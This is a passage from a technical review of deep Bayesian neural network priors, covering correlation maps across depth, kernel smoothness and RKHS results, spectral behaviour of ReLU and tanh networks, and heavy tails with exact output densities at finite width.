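Since n = L − 1, the rate is 9π²/(2L²) for large L, which Hayou and colleagues obtained with this argument. If the outputs have variance 1, the difference between the outputs at two inputs of equal norm has standard deviation √(2(1 − c)), or about 3π/L, so it shrinks in inverse proportion to depth. The function becomes constant only among inputs of the same norm, because the output still scales with the input.

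The formula is a poor guide at ordinary depths. The next table compares it with the iterated map for two orthogonal inputs.

| Hidden layers n | 1 − c from the map | 9π²/(2n²) | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.128 | 0.444 | 3.5 times too large |
| 100 | 0.00357 | 0.00444 | 24% |
| 1,000 | 0.0000431 | 0.0000444 | 3% |

The error does not fall below 10% until about 265 hidden layers. Most of it comes from ignoring the starting point. Keeping the initial value ε₀ gives

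1 − c ≈ (1/√ε₀ + 0.150n)^(−2),

which is 24% too large at n = 10 and 9% too large at n = 100. For nearby inputs it gives a very slow change: if 1 − c starts at 0.0001, it takes about 276 hidden layers to halve.

### How the activation function sets the rate

The power 3/2 in the ReLU expansion comes from the kink at zero. Two very similar inputs usually fall on the same side of the kink at a given unit, where ReLU is linear, but at a few units they fall on opposite sides, and those units produce the extra term. An activation function without a kink gives ε² instead, which is much smaller when ε is small. Hayou and colleagues show that in the critical case a layer then changes ε to about ε − ε²/β, with

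β = 2 E[φ′(√q* Z)²] / (q* E[φ″(√q* Z)²]).

Now 1/ε grows by 1/β per layer, so 1 − c falls as β/L instead of 1/L². The result covers tanh and ELU, which equals z for positive z and e^z − 1 for negative z. In the critical error-function example, β is 2.5. From a starting correlation of 0.5, 1 − c is still 0.113 at L = 21, compared with 0.045 for ReLU.

Hayou and colleagues conclude that independent Gaussian weights give a non-degenerate prior on functions only with critical variances and a smooth activation function of this kind. This conclusion is too strong if it concerns the limit of infinite depth, because β/L also tends to zero. At a given depth, though, the modeller can make β as large as needed. For tanh, β goes to infinity along the critical line as the bias variance goes to zero, and a bias standard deviation of 0.05 gives a β of about 50. Hayou and colleagues suggest choosing β close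 to L.

But lowering the bias variance along the critical line also lowers q*, which keeps the pre-activations in the middle of the tanh curve, where it is almost straight. Caesar notes that a critical network preserves distances exactly only where it is linear. A very deep tanh network can therefore keep the correlations it received from the input, but only because each layer barely changes them.

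Experiments with trained networks agree with the ranking of the rates. Hayou and colleagues trained networks with 200 layers of 300 units for 100 passes through the data. On MNIST, critical initialisation gave a test accuracy of 93.6% for ReLU, 97.2% for tanh and 97.6% for ELU. On CIFAR-10, ReLU reached 36.6% and tanh 44.1%. With ω = s = 1, an ordered setting, all three activation functions stayed at about 10% on both data sets, no better than guessing. For ReLU this setting has χ = 0.5 and a depth scale of 1.4 layers, so the networks were almost 140 depth scales deep. These results measure how well gradient descent works from a given initialisation, so a Bayesian posterior under the same prior need not fail in the same way.

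### Composing squared-exponential kernels

The drift towards constant functions also appears in kernels that nobody derived from a particular neural network. Duvenaud, Rippel and colleagues (2014), in *Avoiding pathologies in very deep networks*, studied the squared-exponential kernel exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2), a common choice in Gaussian process regression. Any kernel is an inner product of features, meaning fixed functions of the input. One can therefore replace x and x′ in the squared-exponential kernel by their features under another kernel k. The squared distance between the two feature vectors is k(x, x) − 2k(x, x′) + k(x′, x′). If k has variance 1 at every input, the composed kernel is

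exp(k(x, x′) − 1).

Repeatedly composing the squared-exponential kernel with itself applies the map c → e^(c−1) at each step, where c is the correlation between the function's values at two inputs. A correlation near zero rises to 0.368 after one step, 0.732 after five and 0.842 after ten. Duvenaud and colleagues show that the correlation tends to 1 for every pair of inputs, so the limiting prior contains only constant functions.

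The slope of this map at c = 1 is exactly 1, so the construction is critical, and 1 − c falls as 2/n after n steps. The constant limit also depends on the length scale w, the distance over which the kernel decays. With w included, the map becomes exp((c − 1)/w²), and its slope at 1 is 1/w². The map is ordered when w is above 1, with exponential convergence to a constant. At w = 0.8 it is chaotic, and correlations settle at about 0.38 rather than 1.

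Duvenaud and colleagues did not take the result as evidence against deep models. They thought a fixed computation, however deep, is unlikely to produce a useful representation unless it is chosen for the problem or learned from data. An infinitely wide network under a Gaussian process prior has fixed features in this sense.

### Accuracy at different depths

Lee and colleagues tested how depth affects prediction by using the kernels of infinitely wide networks to classify images from MNIST and CIFAR-10. They treated classification as regression on the class labels and computed the exact Gaussian process prediction. For each depth and activation function, they tried 900 combinations of variances, with ω² between 0.1 and 5 and s² between 0 and 2. The table gives the depth that did best on validation data and the test accuracy at that depth.

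| Training images | ReLU: best L | ReLU: accuracy | Tanh: best L | Tanh: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 100 | 101 | 77.4% | 101 | 77.4% |
| MNIST, 1,000 | 21 | 92.8% | 21 | 92.7% |
| MNIST, 10,000 | 8 | 97.7% | 3 | 97.7% |
| MNIST, 50,000 | 2 | 98.8% | 2 | 98.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 100 | 4 | 26.7% | 11 | 27.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 1,000 | 8 | 36.1% | 51 | 37.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 10,000 | 6 | 47.8% | 8 | 47.7% |
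| CIFAR-10, 45,000 | 4 | 55.7% | 4 | 55.6% |

On MNIST, the best depth falls steadily as the training set grows, and one hidden layer is enough with all 50,000 images. CIFAR-10 shows no clear trend, although the best kernel for the full training set was not very deep either. The table does not show how much worse the other depths were, so 101 layers may be only slightly better with 100 images. A trained ReLU network with L = 3 did about as well on those images, at 77.9%.

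The variances mattered more as depth increased. Accuracy was highest near the critical line and dropped faster with distance from it in deeper networks. For ReLU with one hidden layer and 50,000 MNIST images, the best ω² was 0.10, far below the critical value of 2, because a single layer does little harm even when ω² is far from critical. At L = 101 the best value was 1.79.

Even 1.79 is well inside the ordered region for a network this deep. It gives χ = 0.895 and a depth scale of about nine layers, so the network is about eleven depth scales deep. Each hidden layer multiplies the gap between the variance and the covariance by at most 0.895, so a hundred layers shrink the gap by a factor of more than 60,000 and leave the kernel almost constant. Yet this kernel classified 77% of the test digits correctly with 100 training examples.

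### Why a nearly constant kernel can still support learning

The explanation is the noise variance of the Gaussian process, which Lee and colleagues set to 10^(−10) by default and raised only if the matrix calculation failed. With so little noise, even tiny differences between covariances affect the model's predictions.

Suppose the kernel is A + δM(x, x′), where A is a constant, M describes how the covariance varies between inputs, and δ is a small number that shrinks with depth. Multiplying the kernel and the noise variance σ² by the same number does not change the predictive mean kᵀC⁻¹y, so we can divide both by δ to get the kernel A/δ + M and the noise variance σ²/δ. The large constant A/δ only makes the prior vague about the function's overall level, which the data soon determine. If σ² shrinks in proportion to δ, the model learns as well as one with the kernel M and an unknown offset.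 If σ² stays fixed, the effective noise σ²/δ grows without limit and the prediction flattens to the average of the targets.

Suppose we observe noisy targets at two orthogonal inputs to a wide ReLU network with He scaling and output variance 1. The posterior mean reproduces a fraction (1 − c)/(1 − c + σ²) of the difference between the two targets, where c is the prior correlation between the two outputs and σ² is the noise variance. With σ² = 0.01, the fraction is 99% at L = 2 but 26% at L = 101, where 1 − c is 0.00357. Reducing σ² to 0.0001 raises the fraction at L = 101 to 97%.

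Changing the output scale works too. Multiplying the output variance by 280 at L = 101 makes the product of the variance and 1 − c equal to 1, and the model again reproduces 99% of the difference with σ² = 0.01. This is the better remedy if the targets have noise of that size, because it also gives sensible predictive variances. The prior standard deviation of the output at a single input is then almost 17. Most of this comes from the shared offset, so it is more reasonable than it looks for targets of ordinary size.

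Adjusting the noise and scale cannot restore differences that M no longer contains, but in the ordered case M retains them. For the two pairs in the error-function example, which start with correlations 0.5 and 0.99, the ratio of their 1 − c values is 50 at L = 1, 24 at L = 11 and 20 at L = 21, and it settles near 19. A suitably rescaled model can therefore still distinguish near inputs from distant ones at any depth. This is why the 101-layer kernel of Lee and colleagues could work despite being ordered.

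In the critical case the ratio falls from 50 to 20 to 12 at the same depths and tends to 1. The ReLU kernel behaves the same way. At L = 1, the value of 1 − c for inputs 30 degrees apart is 13% of the value for inputs at a right angle. At L = 101 it is 85%, with values of 0.00302 and 0.00357. After rescaling, the prior approaches a constant plus independent noise at every input, as in the chaotic case. As depth grows, the model can still fit its training data but learns less about new inputs. This matters mainly at great depth, because critical networks lose the contrast between near and distant pairs slowly.

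Ordered networks also have a practical depth limit. Lee and colleagues point out that the differences in the kernel eventually become too small for the computer to represent, and accuracy then falls to chance. With χ = 0.9, a gap that starts near 1 shrinks to the default noise variance of 10^(−10) after about 220 layers, and to the limit of double-precision arithmetic, about 10^(−16), after about 350.

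## Depth and the smoothness of the functions

A function can stay very close to a constant and still have a jagged graph, so the drift of correlations towards 1 does not determine how rough a deep network's functions are at small scales. The effect of depth on roughness depends on the activation function. Neal (1994), in *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks*, found that each added layer of step-function units makes the functions rougher. Bietti and Bach (2020), in *Deep Equals Shallow for ReLU Networks in Kernel Regimes*, proved that added ReLU layers leave the order of smoothness unchanged.

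### Step-function units

A step-function unit outputs one fixed value if its pre-activation is negative and another if it is positive. One measure of roughness for a network of these units is the expected squared difference between the network's outputs at two nearby inputs. In the infinite-width limit, this grows as r^α, where r is the distance between the inputs. Neal found that α is about 1 with one hidden layer, 1/2 with two and 1/4 with three.

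A random function with a well-behaved slope has α = 2, because halving the distance between two inputs halves the typical difference between their outputs. Brownian motion, the path of a randomly jostled particle, has α = 1 and is continuous but has no slope anywhere. Smaller values of α mean even rougher functions. At α = 1/4, moving two inputs 10,000 times closer reduces the expected squared difference between their outputs only tenfold.

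The exponent halves because a step unit's output changes only when its pre-activation changes sign. Let D be the expected squared difference between a unit's pre-activations at the two inputs, so that they typically differ by about √D. For the sign to change, both must lie within about √D of zero, and the probability of this is proportional to √D. Each sign change shifts the unit's output by a fixed amount, however small D is, so the expected squared difference in the next layer is proportional to √D. First-layer pre-activations are linear in the input, so D starts out proportional to r², and after successive hidden layers it is proportional to r, r^(1/2) and r^(1/4).

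Neal concluded that with many such layers the prior concentrates on functions that nobody could learn, because the value at one input carries almost no information about the values at nearby inputs. The correlation map supports this. For units that output −1 or 1 and have no biases, each layer changes a correlation c to (2/π) arcsin c. Adding layers shrinks every correlation strictly between −1 and 1 towards zero, leaving independent noise in the limit. The slope of the map at c = 1 is infinite, so step-function networks are chaotic for every choice of weight variance. For networks with several hidden layers, Neal thought it more interesting to combine Gaussian and non-Gaussian priors.

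### Smoothness as a decay of frequencies

Bietti and Bach studied wide networks without biases whose inputs lie on the unit sphere. Let d be the number of input coordinates, so that d = 3 gives the surface of an ordinary ball. Any reasonable function on the sphere is a sum of spherical harmonics, which generalize the sine and cosine waves on a circle. Each harmonic has a whole-number frequency k, which is 0 for constant functions and 1 for linear functions. Harmonics with higher k oscillate faster.

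With Gaussian weights, the covariance depends only on the angle between two inputs. One can then draw a function from the prior by giving each harmonic an independent Gaussian coefficient whose variance μ_k depends only on the frequency k. These variances are the eigenvalues of the covariance kernel. The faster they fall as k grows, the smoother the drawn functions are, because they have less high-frequency variation.

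For ReLU networks with at least two hidden layers (L ≥ 3), Bietti and Bach proved that μ_k falls as k^(−d−2) regardless of depth. The number of harmonics of frequency k grows as k^(d−2), so the total variance at frequency k falls as k^(−4) in any dimension. At high frequencies, doubling k therefore divides the total variance by about 16.

The eigenvalues also define the RKHS norm. The squared norm of a function is the sum of its squared coefficients, each divided by the corresponding μ_k. If the eigenvalues of two kernels decay at the same rate, the kernels' norms differ by at most a constant factor, so the kernels have the same RKHS. This is what "deep equals shallow" means in the paper's title.

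### Why the ReLU exponent does not change

The proof derives the decay from the kernel's behaviour at nearly identical and nearly opposite inputs. Let 1 − t be the cosine of the angle between two inputs. If the kernel near t = 0 is a polynomial in t plus a multiple of t^ν, where ν is not a whole number, and has a similar form near opposite inputs, then μ_k falls as k^(−d−2ν+1). The polynomial part is smooth and does not affect the rate.

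With one hidden layer, the ReLU kernel is

1 − t + at^(3/2) + smaller terms,

where a = 2√2/(3π), or about 0.300, as in the correlation map for critical ReLU networks. A second hidden layer applies the same map again, with t replaced by t − at^(3/2):

1 − (t − at^(3/2)) + a(t − at^(3/2))^(3/2) = 1 − t + 2at^(3/2) + smaller terms.

The outer map has slope 1, so it leaves the inner t^(3/2) term unchanged. It also adds another term of the same size. At depth L the coefficient is (L − 1)a and the exponent is still 3/2, which gives the decay k^(−d−2).

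The step function behaves differently because its kernel's expansion has no term in t. For units that output 0 or 1, the kernel with one hidden layer is 1 − b√t, with b = √2/π. Each further layer takes another square root, which halves the exponent of t, so the exponent is 1/2^(L−1) at depth L. For inputs a small distance r apart, t is about r²/2, so the kernel differs from 1 by an amount proportional to r raised to twice that exponent. The power of r is therefore 1, 1/2 and 1/4 at L = 2, 3 and 4, which is Neal's halving in different notation.

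Bietti and Bach note that the RKHS grows with depth, so the kernel can approximate more functions, which might suggest a benefit. Neal regarded the same change as a defect in the prior. A larger RKHS admits rougher functions but weakens the assumptions about how nearby outputs are related.

The ReLU theorem starts at L = 3 because a network with one hidden layer and no biases has zero variance at every odd frequency above 1. ReLU(z) equals z/2 + |z|/2, so such a network computes a linear function plus a function that takes the same value at x and −x. It therefore can't learn a cubic wave, for example, however much data it is given. A second hidden layer removes this restriction.

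The constant in front of k^(−d−2) grows linearly with depth. The table shows how the high-frequency variance changes with depth, in common units, using the coefficients from Bietti and Bach's proof.

| High-frequency variance | L = 2 | L = 3 | L = 4 | L = 5 | L = 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even frequencies | 2 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 4.2 | 100 |
| Odd frequencies | 0 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 3.8 | 100 |

### Other activation functions and familiar kernels

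*Beyond ReLU* (Holzmüller and Schölpple, 2025) extends the theorem to activation functions that are infinitely smooth except at zero. If the activation is continuous but one of its derivatives jumps at zero, the RKHS is the same at every depth from L = 2 with random biases. Without biases, this generally holds from L = 3. The smoothness of the resulting functions depends on which derivative jumps. ELU, whose slope is continuous but whose second derivative jumps, gives functions one order smoother than ReLU does.

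Depth can still change the RKHS if the activation function has no such jump. If the activation function is a polynomial of degree p, the RKHS contains only polynomials of degree up to p^(L−1). For p = 2, the maximum degree rises from 2 at L = 2 to 16 at L = 5. With tanh and random biases, the eigenvalues fall faster than any power of k at every depth, but Holzmüller and Schölpple leave open whether the RKHS stays the same as depth increases.

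The neural tangent kernel describes how gradient descent changes a very wide network. For ReLU networks, its eigenvalues fall as k^(−d), the same rate as for the Laplace kernel exp(−c‖x − x′‖), which has no layers. *On the Similarity between the Laplace and Neural Tangent Kernels* (2020) showed this for one hidden layer with biases, and Chen and Xu proved it for deep networks in *Deep Neural Tangent Kernel and Laplace Kernel Have the Same RKHS* (2020).

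The function prior's kernel has the same RKHS as a Matérn kernel of order 3/2. Matérn kernels are a standard family in Gaussian process regression, indexed by their smoothness. The Laplace kernel is the member of order 1/2, so the function prior is smoother than a Gaussian process with a Laplace kernel. A modeller who cares only about the order of smoothness could therefore replace a wide ReLU network of any depth L ≥ 3 with a Matérn kernel of order 3/2.

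### Accuracy of deep and shallow kernels

Bietti and Bach tested the kernels on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of small pictures of clothing. They fitted the class labels of 50,000 training images by regression and used 10,000 other images to choose the regularisation strength, which plays the role of the noise variance. The table gives the test accuracy of the function prior's kernel.

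| | L = 2 | L = 3 | L = 4 | L = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.60% | 98.67% | 98.66% | 98.65% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 90.75% | 90.87% | 90.89% | 90.88% |

Bietti and Bach attribute the slightly lower accuracy at L = 2 to the missing odd frequencies. The other depths have practically the same accuracy. But four hidden layers are too few to show much of the drift towards constant functions, and tuning the regularisation for each kernel compensates for part of it.

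They also compared finite networks with one and two layers of random ReLU units on inputs with four coordinates, fitting only the output weights. The shallow network predicted better despite having fewer weights, and Bietti and Bach suggest that depth may even be harmful in finite networks of this kind. But the target function took the same value at x and −x. This suits a network with one hidden layer, which cannot mistakenly fit odd frequencies above 1, so the experiment is weak evidence against depth in general.

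### Drawn functions are rougher than the RKHS

Functions drawn from a Gaussian process are not in its RKHS, so deep and shallow priors with the same RKHS do not necessarily produce the same functions. The squared RKHS norm of a drawn function is a sum of infinitely many terms, each a squared coefficient divided by that coefficient's variance μ_k. Each term has mean 1, so the sum is infinite. *Gaussian Processes with Sample Paths in Reproducing Kernel Banach Spaces* (2026) states the classical result that a draw lies in the RKHS with probability zero whenever the RKHS is infinite-dimensional.

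A draw may still lie in the larger RKHS of another kernel. *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2025) explains Driscoll's 1973 theorem that the probability of this is always either 0 or 1. Sobolev spaces make the comparison concrete. A function has Sobolev order s if the sum of its squared coefficients, each multiplied by k^(2s), is finite. Roughly speaking, it then has s derivatives, where s can be a fraction.

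For ReLU, the total variance at frequency k falls as k^(−4), so the sum is finite for orders below 3/2. Holzmüller and Schölpple prove this threshold for draws on the circle and the ordinary sphere. *On the Impacts of the Random Initialization in the Neural Tangent Kernel Theory* (2024) gives an equivalent threshold in any dimension. Members of the RKHS have order d/2 + 1, which is 5/2 on the ordinary sphere. For inputs with 784 coordinates, the number of pixels in an MNIST image, the order is 393. The posterior mean is a weighted sum of kernel functions and belongs to the RKHS, so in high dimensions it is far smoother than functions drawn from the prior.

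Draws from a ReLU prior still have the same order at every depth, because the order depends only on the rate of decay.

On the Sobolev scale, ReLU networks with one hidden layer have every order below 3/2, both at finite width and in the infinite-width limit. Their covariance is the same at every finite width as in the limit, so the expected squared coefficient at each frequency is also the same. This contradicts, for one hidden layer, Holzmüller and Schölpple's conjecture that finite-width ReLU networks have only order 1 and gain half an order in the limit. Finite networks do have kinks in their graphs, so their slope is not continuous. In *Fractal and Regular Geometry of Deep Neural Networks*, Di Lillo, Marinucci and colleagues (2025) proved that the slope becomes continuous in the infinite-width limit at any fixed depth.

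### Smaller ripples with the same slope

As depth increases, the functions drift towards constants, but their order of smoothness stays fixed and their high-frequency variance grows. This is possible because the order of smoothness depends only on how fast the variance decays at very high frequencies, which contain very little of the total variance. *Spectral Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* (Di Lillo, Marinucci and colleagues, 2024) therefore studies the variance at all frequencies, known as the angular power spectrum. It normalises the output variance to 1 and treats the shares at each frequency as a probability distribution.

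On the ordinary sphere, the average of k(k + 1) under this distribution is 2χ^(L−1), where χ is the slope of the correlation map at c = 1. This average is proportional to the mean squared slope of the function. Di Lillo and colleagues call the ordered, critical and chaotic settings low-disorder, sparse and high-disorder. They show that as depth grows, the slopes tend to zero in low-disorder networks (χ < 1), keep the same mean square in sparse networks (χ = 1) and grow exponentially in high-disorder networks (χ > 1).

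With signals of size 1 and no biases, GELU (a smooth relative of ReLU) is low-disorder, ReLU is sparse and tanh is high-disorder. Other variances can move tanh into another class, so the class depends on the whole prior, not just the activation function.

For ReLU, the average of k(k + 1) is exactly 2 at every depth. As the constant's share of the variance grows, the rest must therefore shift to higher frequencies. At L = 81, the kernel recursion leaves only about 0.5% of the variance outside the constant, so the average of k(k + 1) within that 0.5% must be about 400, which corresponds to a frequency of about 20.

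Di Lillo and colleagues estimated the spectrum by simulating networks with 500 units per hidden layer. The table shows the highest frequency needed to account for a given share of the variance.

| | L = 2 | L = 21 | L = 41 | L = 61 | L = 81 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, 99% | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| ReLU, 99.99% | 14 | 36 | 48 | 52 | 59 |
| Tanh, 50% | 1 | 3 | 15 | 77 | 399 |

For ReLU, 99% of the variance eventually moves to the lowest frequencies, while the last hundredth of a percent spreads to higher ones. For tanh, the frequency in the last row grows about fivefold every 20 layers from L = 21 on. This matches the theory, in which typical frequencies grow as the square root of χ^(L−1). Here χ is about 1.18, so 20 layers multiply them by 1.18^10, or about 5.

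In the sparse case, functions from infinitely wide ReLU networks are better pictured as having small ripples all over the sphere than as nearly constant with isolated spikes, which is how Di Lillo and colleagues interpret this case. Isolated spikes would explain steep slopes in a function with so little variance, but the slope in a given direction has the same Gaussian distribution at every point of the sphere, so steep places are equally common in every region and at every depth.

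The correlation formula for critical ReLU networks gives the size of the ripples. For two inputs separated by a small angle θ, in radians, it becomes

1 − c ≈ (θ²/2) / (1 + (L − 1)θ/(3π))².

At angles well below 3π/(L − 1), this is close to θ²/2, the value for a linear function. At much larger angles it levels off at 9π²/(2(L − 1)²). The width and height of the ripples therefore both shrink in inverse proportion to depth, so their slope stays the same. At L = 101, the crossover angle 3π/(L − 1) is about 5 degrees, and the standard deviation of the ripples is about 0.06, compared with 1 for the output as a whole.

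These shrinking ripples become independent noise when a very deep critical kernel is rescaled. Very deep ReLU priors therefore have a version of Neal's problem, although a function drawn from the prior at any finite depth still has a continuous slope.

Critical networks with a smooth activation function behave similarly. Di Lillo and colleagues show that as the depth L increases, the variance of the functions' slopes settles at a positive value, while the variance of their second derivatives grows in proportion to L. The functions become flatter overall but more sharply curved.

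### Contour lines

The later paper by Di Lillo and colleagues measures the sets on which a random function takes a given value, such as the boundary between positive and negative outputs. This boundary would separate the two classes of a classifier that thresholds the output at zero.

For step-function networks, the boundaries are fractals. On the ordinary sphere, a smooth curve has dimension 1 and the whole surface has dimension 2. Where a boundary exists, its dimension can be 1.5 at L = 2, 1.75 at L = 3 and 1.94 at L = 5. This value approaches 2 as L grows because each added layer halves the exponent.

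For ReLU and smooth activation functions, the boundary is an ordinary curve. On a sphere of radius 1, its expected length at output zero is 2πχ^((L−1)/2). A linear function's boundary is a great circle, with length 2π. For ReLU, χ is 1, so the expected length is 2π at every depth. For tanh with signals of size 1 and no biases, the expected length at L = 81 is about 700 times 2π.

For ReLU, the average boundary length stays constant with depth, but the individual functions change greatly. In simulations with 1,000 units per hidden layer, the average gap between a function's highest and lowest values on the sphere fell from 3.0 at L = 2 to 0.64 at L = 81. The function's overall level still has a standard deviation close to 1, so only about a quarter of the functions at L = 81 cross zero. The rest assign the whole sphere to one class, so the boundaries of those that cross zero must be about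 four great circles long on average.

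## Depth and heavy tails at finite width

The output of a wide network at a fixed input is approximately Gaussian. At finite width, its tails are heavier than a Gaussian's, and each added layer makes them heavier. He scaling keeps the variance constant across layers, so depth changes only the higher moments of the distribution.

### A random variance at every layer

Suppose a ReLU network has no biases, its input has norm 1, its first-layer weights have variance 1, and its other layers use He scaling. Given the signals in a hidden layer of width m, the pre-activations in the next layer are independent Gaussians with a common variance of 2/m times the sum of the squared signals. This variance is random because the signals are random.

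Each pre-activation in the layer below is a standard normal variable multiplied by that layer's own standard deviation. Passing through a hidden layer therefore multiplies the variance by

A = (2/m) [ReLU(g₁)² + … + ReLU(gₘ)²],

where g₁, …, gₘ are independent standard normal variables. The factors of different layers are independent, and the first layer's pre-activations have variance exactly 1. The output is therefore

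f = √(A₁A₂⋯A_{L−1}) Z,

where Z is standard normal and independent of the factors. This holds exactly at every width and depth.

Each factor has mean 1, but its variance depends on the width. ReLU(g)² equals g² half the time and is zero otherwise, so 2 ReLU(g)² has mean 1 and mean square 4 × 3/2 = 6. Its variance is therefore 5, and averaging over m units gives 5/m. Of this, 4/m comes from variation in the sizes of the active signals and 1/m from variation in the number of active units. In a linear network with weight variance 1/m, the factor is the average of m squared standard normals and has variance 2/m.

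The logarithm of the output's random variance is a sum of L − 1 independent terms, so its spread grows with depth. Each term has a slightly negative mean, about −5/(2m), because the logarithm falls more for a shortfall below 1 than it rises for an equal excess. In a deep network, most draws of the weights therefore give a variance below 1, and rare draws with a much larger variance keep the mean at 1.

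### The kurtosis formula

The fourth moment of a standard normal is 3, so the fourth moment of f is 3 times the mean of the squared product of the factors. Each A² has mean 1 + 5/m, and f has variance 1. The kurtosis is therefore

3 ((m + 5)/m)^(L−1) for ReLU networks, and 3 ((m + 2)/m)^(L−1) for linear ones.

Noci and colleagues obtained both formulas from the exact densities. The weight variances cancel out, so rescaling the weights cannot remove the heavy tails.

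| Kurtosis, ReLU | L = 2 | L = 5 | L = 11 | L = 51 | L = 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| m = 10 | 4.50 | 15.2 | 173 | 1.9 billion | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ |
| m = 100 | 3.15 | 3.65 | 4.89 | 34.4 | 395 |
| m = 1,000 | 3.02 | 3.06 | 3.15 | 3.85 | 4.94 |

When the width is large, the formula is close to 3e^(5(L−1)/m), so the kurtosis depends almost entirely on the ratio of depth to width. A network made ten times deeper has to be about ten times wider to keep the same kurtosis. For example, a network with L = 11 and m = 100 has almost the same kurtosis as one with L = 101 and m = 1,000.

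If the hidden layers have different widths, each layer of width m multiplies the kurtosis by its own factor of 1 + 5/m, so a single narrow layer can raise it more than many wide ones. Ten hidden layers of width 1,000 together multiply the kurtosis by 1.05, while one hidden layer of width 10 multiplies it by 1.5.

Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2021), in *Exact marginal prior distributions of finite Bayesian neural networks*, plotted the output density for linear networks with three hidden layers, the middle one a bottleneck. They judged the density with a narrow bottleneck to be more like that of a uniformly narrow network than that of a wide one. With hidden widths of 100, 2 and 100, however, the kurtosis is 6.2, which is closer to the 3.2 of a network with all three widths equal to 100 than to the 24 of one with all three equal to 2.

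### Tails that depend on depth alone

*Understanding Priors in Bayesian Neural Networks at the Unit Level* (Vladimirova, Verbeek and colleagues, 2019) describes the far tails with a measure that does not involve the width. A random variable is sub-Weibull with tail parameter θ if, for some scale c, the probability that its absolute value exceeds u is at most a constant times exp(−(u/c)^(1/θ)). A larger θ allows heavier tails. A Gaussian has θ = 1/2, and an exponential tail has θ = 1.

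They proved that ℓ/2 is the smallest valid tail parameter for a unit at layer ℓ, both before and after its activation function. The output of a depth-L network therefore has tail parameter L/2. Ignoring constants, its tail probability falls as exp(−u²) at L = 1, exp(−u) at L = 2 and exp(−√u) at L = 4.

A product of L independent standard normals shows where the exponent comes from. The most likely way for the product to reach a large value u is for every factor to have size about u^(1/L). The probability of this is roughly exp(−L u^(2/L)/2), which matches the theorem's exponent of 2/L. Vladimirova and colleagues instead prove the theorem using moments. The k-th root of a Gaussian's k-th absolute moment grows as √k, and each layer of Gaussian weights contributes a factor of √k.

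The theorem requires an activation function that grows linearly in at least one direction and no faster than linearly in either. ReLU and ELU qualify, but tanh does not. Because tanh is bounded, the variance of the next pre-activation is bounded too, and the pre-activation's tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's at any depth. The variance still fluctuates at finite width, so the kurtosis exceeds 3 in a tanh network with at least one hidden layer.

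All moments of the output are finite, even in very deep ReLU networks. *Minimaxity and Admissibility of Bayesian Neural Networks* also considers priors in which the variance s has a density proportional to (1 + s)^(−b−1) for a constant b. The resulting tails follow a power law, so they are heavier than those of any finite-depth ReLU network with Gaussian weights.

### Why the bulk can still be nearly Gaussian

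The tail parameter is L/2 whether the width is 10 or 10 million, yet the distribution tends to a Gaussian as the width grows. This is consistent because the tail parameter describes only the limit of very large outputs, and in wider networks that limiting behaviour begins at larger outputs.

In a linear network with one hidden layer of m units and output variance 1, the density of the output f eventually falls as e^(−√m|f|). The logarithm of a standard Gaussian density has slope −f at f > 0, so the Gaussian falls more slowly than this exponential until f reaches about √m. The network's density follows the Gaussian closely at first, and its exponential tail appears only at around √m standard deviations, which is about ten for 100 hidden units.

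Extra layers push this point much further out. In a deep linear network, a large output most likely arises from a moderately large final Gaussian variable, z, together with a small increase in the variance at every layer. Minimising the combined improbability gives a factor of 1 + z²/m per hidden layer, and hence

f² = z² (1 + z²/m)^(L−1).

If z² is much smaller than m/(L − 1), f is close to z and the tail looks Gaussian. The sub-Weibull form applies when z² is much larger than m. With m = 100 and L = 11, even z² = m corresponds to an output of 320 standard deviations, whose probability is of order e^(−203), so the limiting tail of this network will never be seen in a sample. The kurtosis describes the departures from a Gaussian that do occur in practice.

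Vladimirova and colleagues illustrated their theorem with a 100-layer ReLU network whose widths fall steadily from 1,000 to 10, and drew 100,000 sets of weights. The tenth layer has tail parameter 5, but its kurtosis, ignoring biases, is only 3.14. The hundredth layer has a very flat distribution in their plot, and the formula gives it a kurtosis of about 23. On a logarithmic scale, the eight hidden layers with widths from 90 down to 20 account for about two-fifths of the increase between these two layers. The experiment therefore shows the effect of narrow layers as much as the effect of depth.

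The same caution applies when they interpret the prior as a penalty. A density that behaves as exp(−|u|^(2/ℓ)) corresponds to a penalty on |u|^(2/ℓ), so they liken the prior on second-layer units to the lasso, a regression method that penalises absolute values and sets some coefficients exactly to zero. But in a wide network, the penalty on a second-layer unit is close to quadratic over the range where nearly all the unit's values lie, so the comparison with the lasso holds only in the far tail.

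### The exact densities

Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan and Noci and colleagues independently found the exact density of the output at one input, for linear and ReLU networks without biases. The linear case uses the Meijer G-function, a very general function that includes the exponential and the Bessel functions as special cases. The version needed here is

G(z | b₁, …, b_L) = (1/2πi) ∫ z^(−s) Γ(b₁ + s)⋯Γ(b_L + s) ds,

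where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers, and the integral follows a path in the complex plane that keeps the poles of the gamma functions on its left. Let κ be the product of the standard deviations of the weights in all L layers, times the norm of the input. The density of the output is

p(f) = G( f²/(2^L κ²) | 0, (m − 1)/2, …, (m − 1)/2 ) / [ √(2^L π) κ Γ(m/2)^(L−1) ],

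with (m − 1)/2 appearing L − 1 times. At L = 1, this is the ordinary Gaussian density.

The gamma functions come from the moments of f², which is κ² times a product of independent chi-squared variables. A chi-squared variable with k degrees of freedom is the sum of k squared independent standard normals. The product has one variable with m degrees of freedom for each hidden layer and one with a single degree of freedom for the output. The moments of each variable involve ratios of gamma functions, and the moments of independent variables multiply. The density with the resulting moments can be written as a G-function.

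The mathematics is older than its use for neural network priors. *Bayesian neural network unit priors and generalized Weibull-tail property* (2021) traces the use of Meijer G-functions for products of normal variables to Springer and Thompson in 1970. Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan learned after finishing their work that their result for linear networks follows from known facts about products of random matrices.

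With one hidden layer, the density becomes

p(f) = [1/(√π κ Γ(m/2))] (|f|/2κ)^((m−1)/2) K_{(m−1)/2}(|f|/κ),

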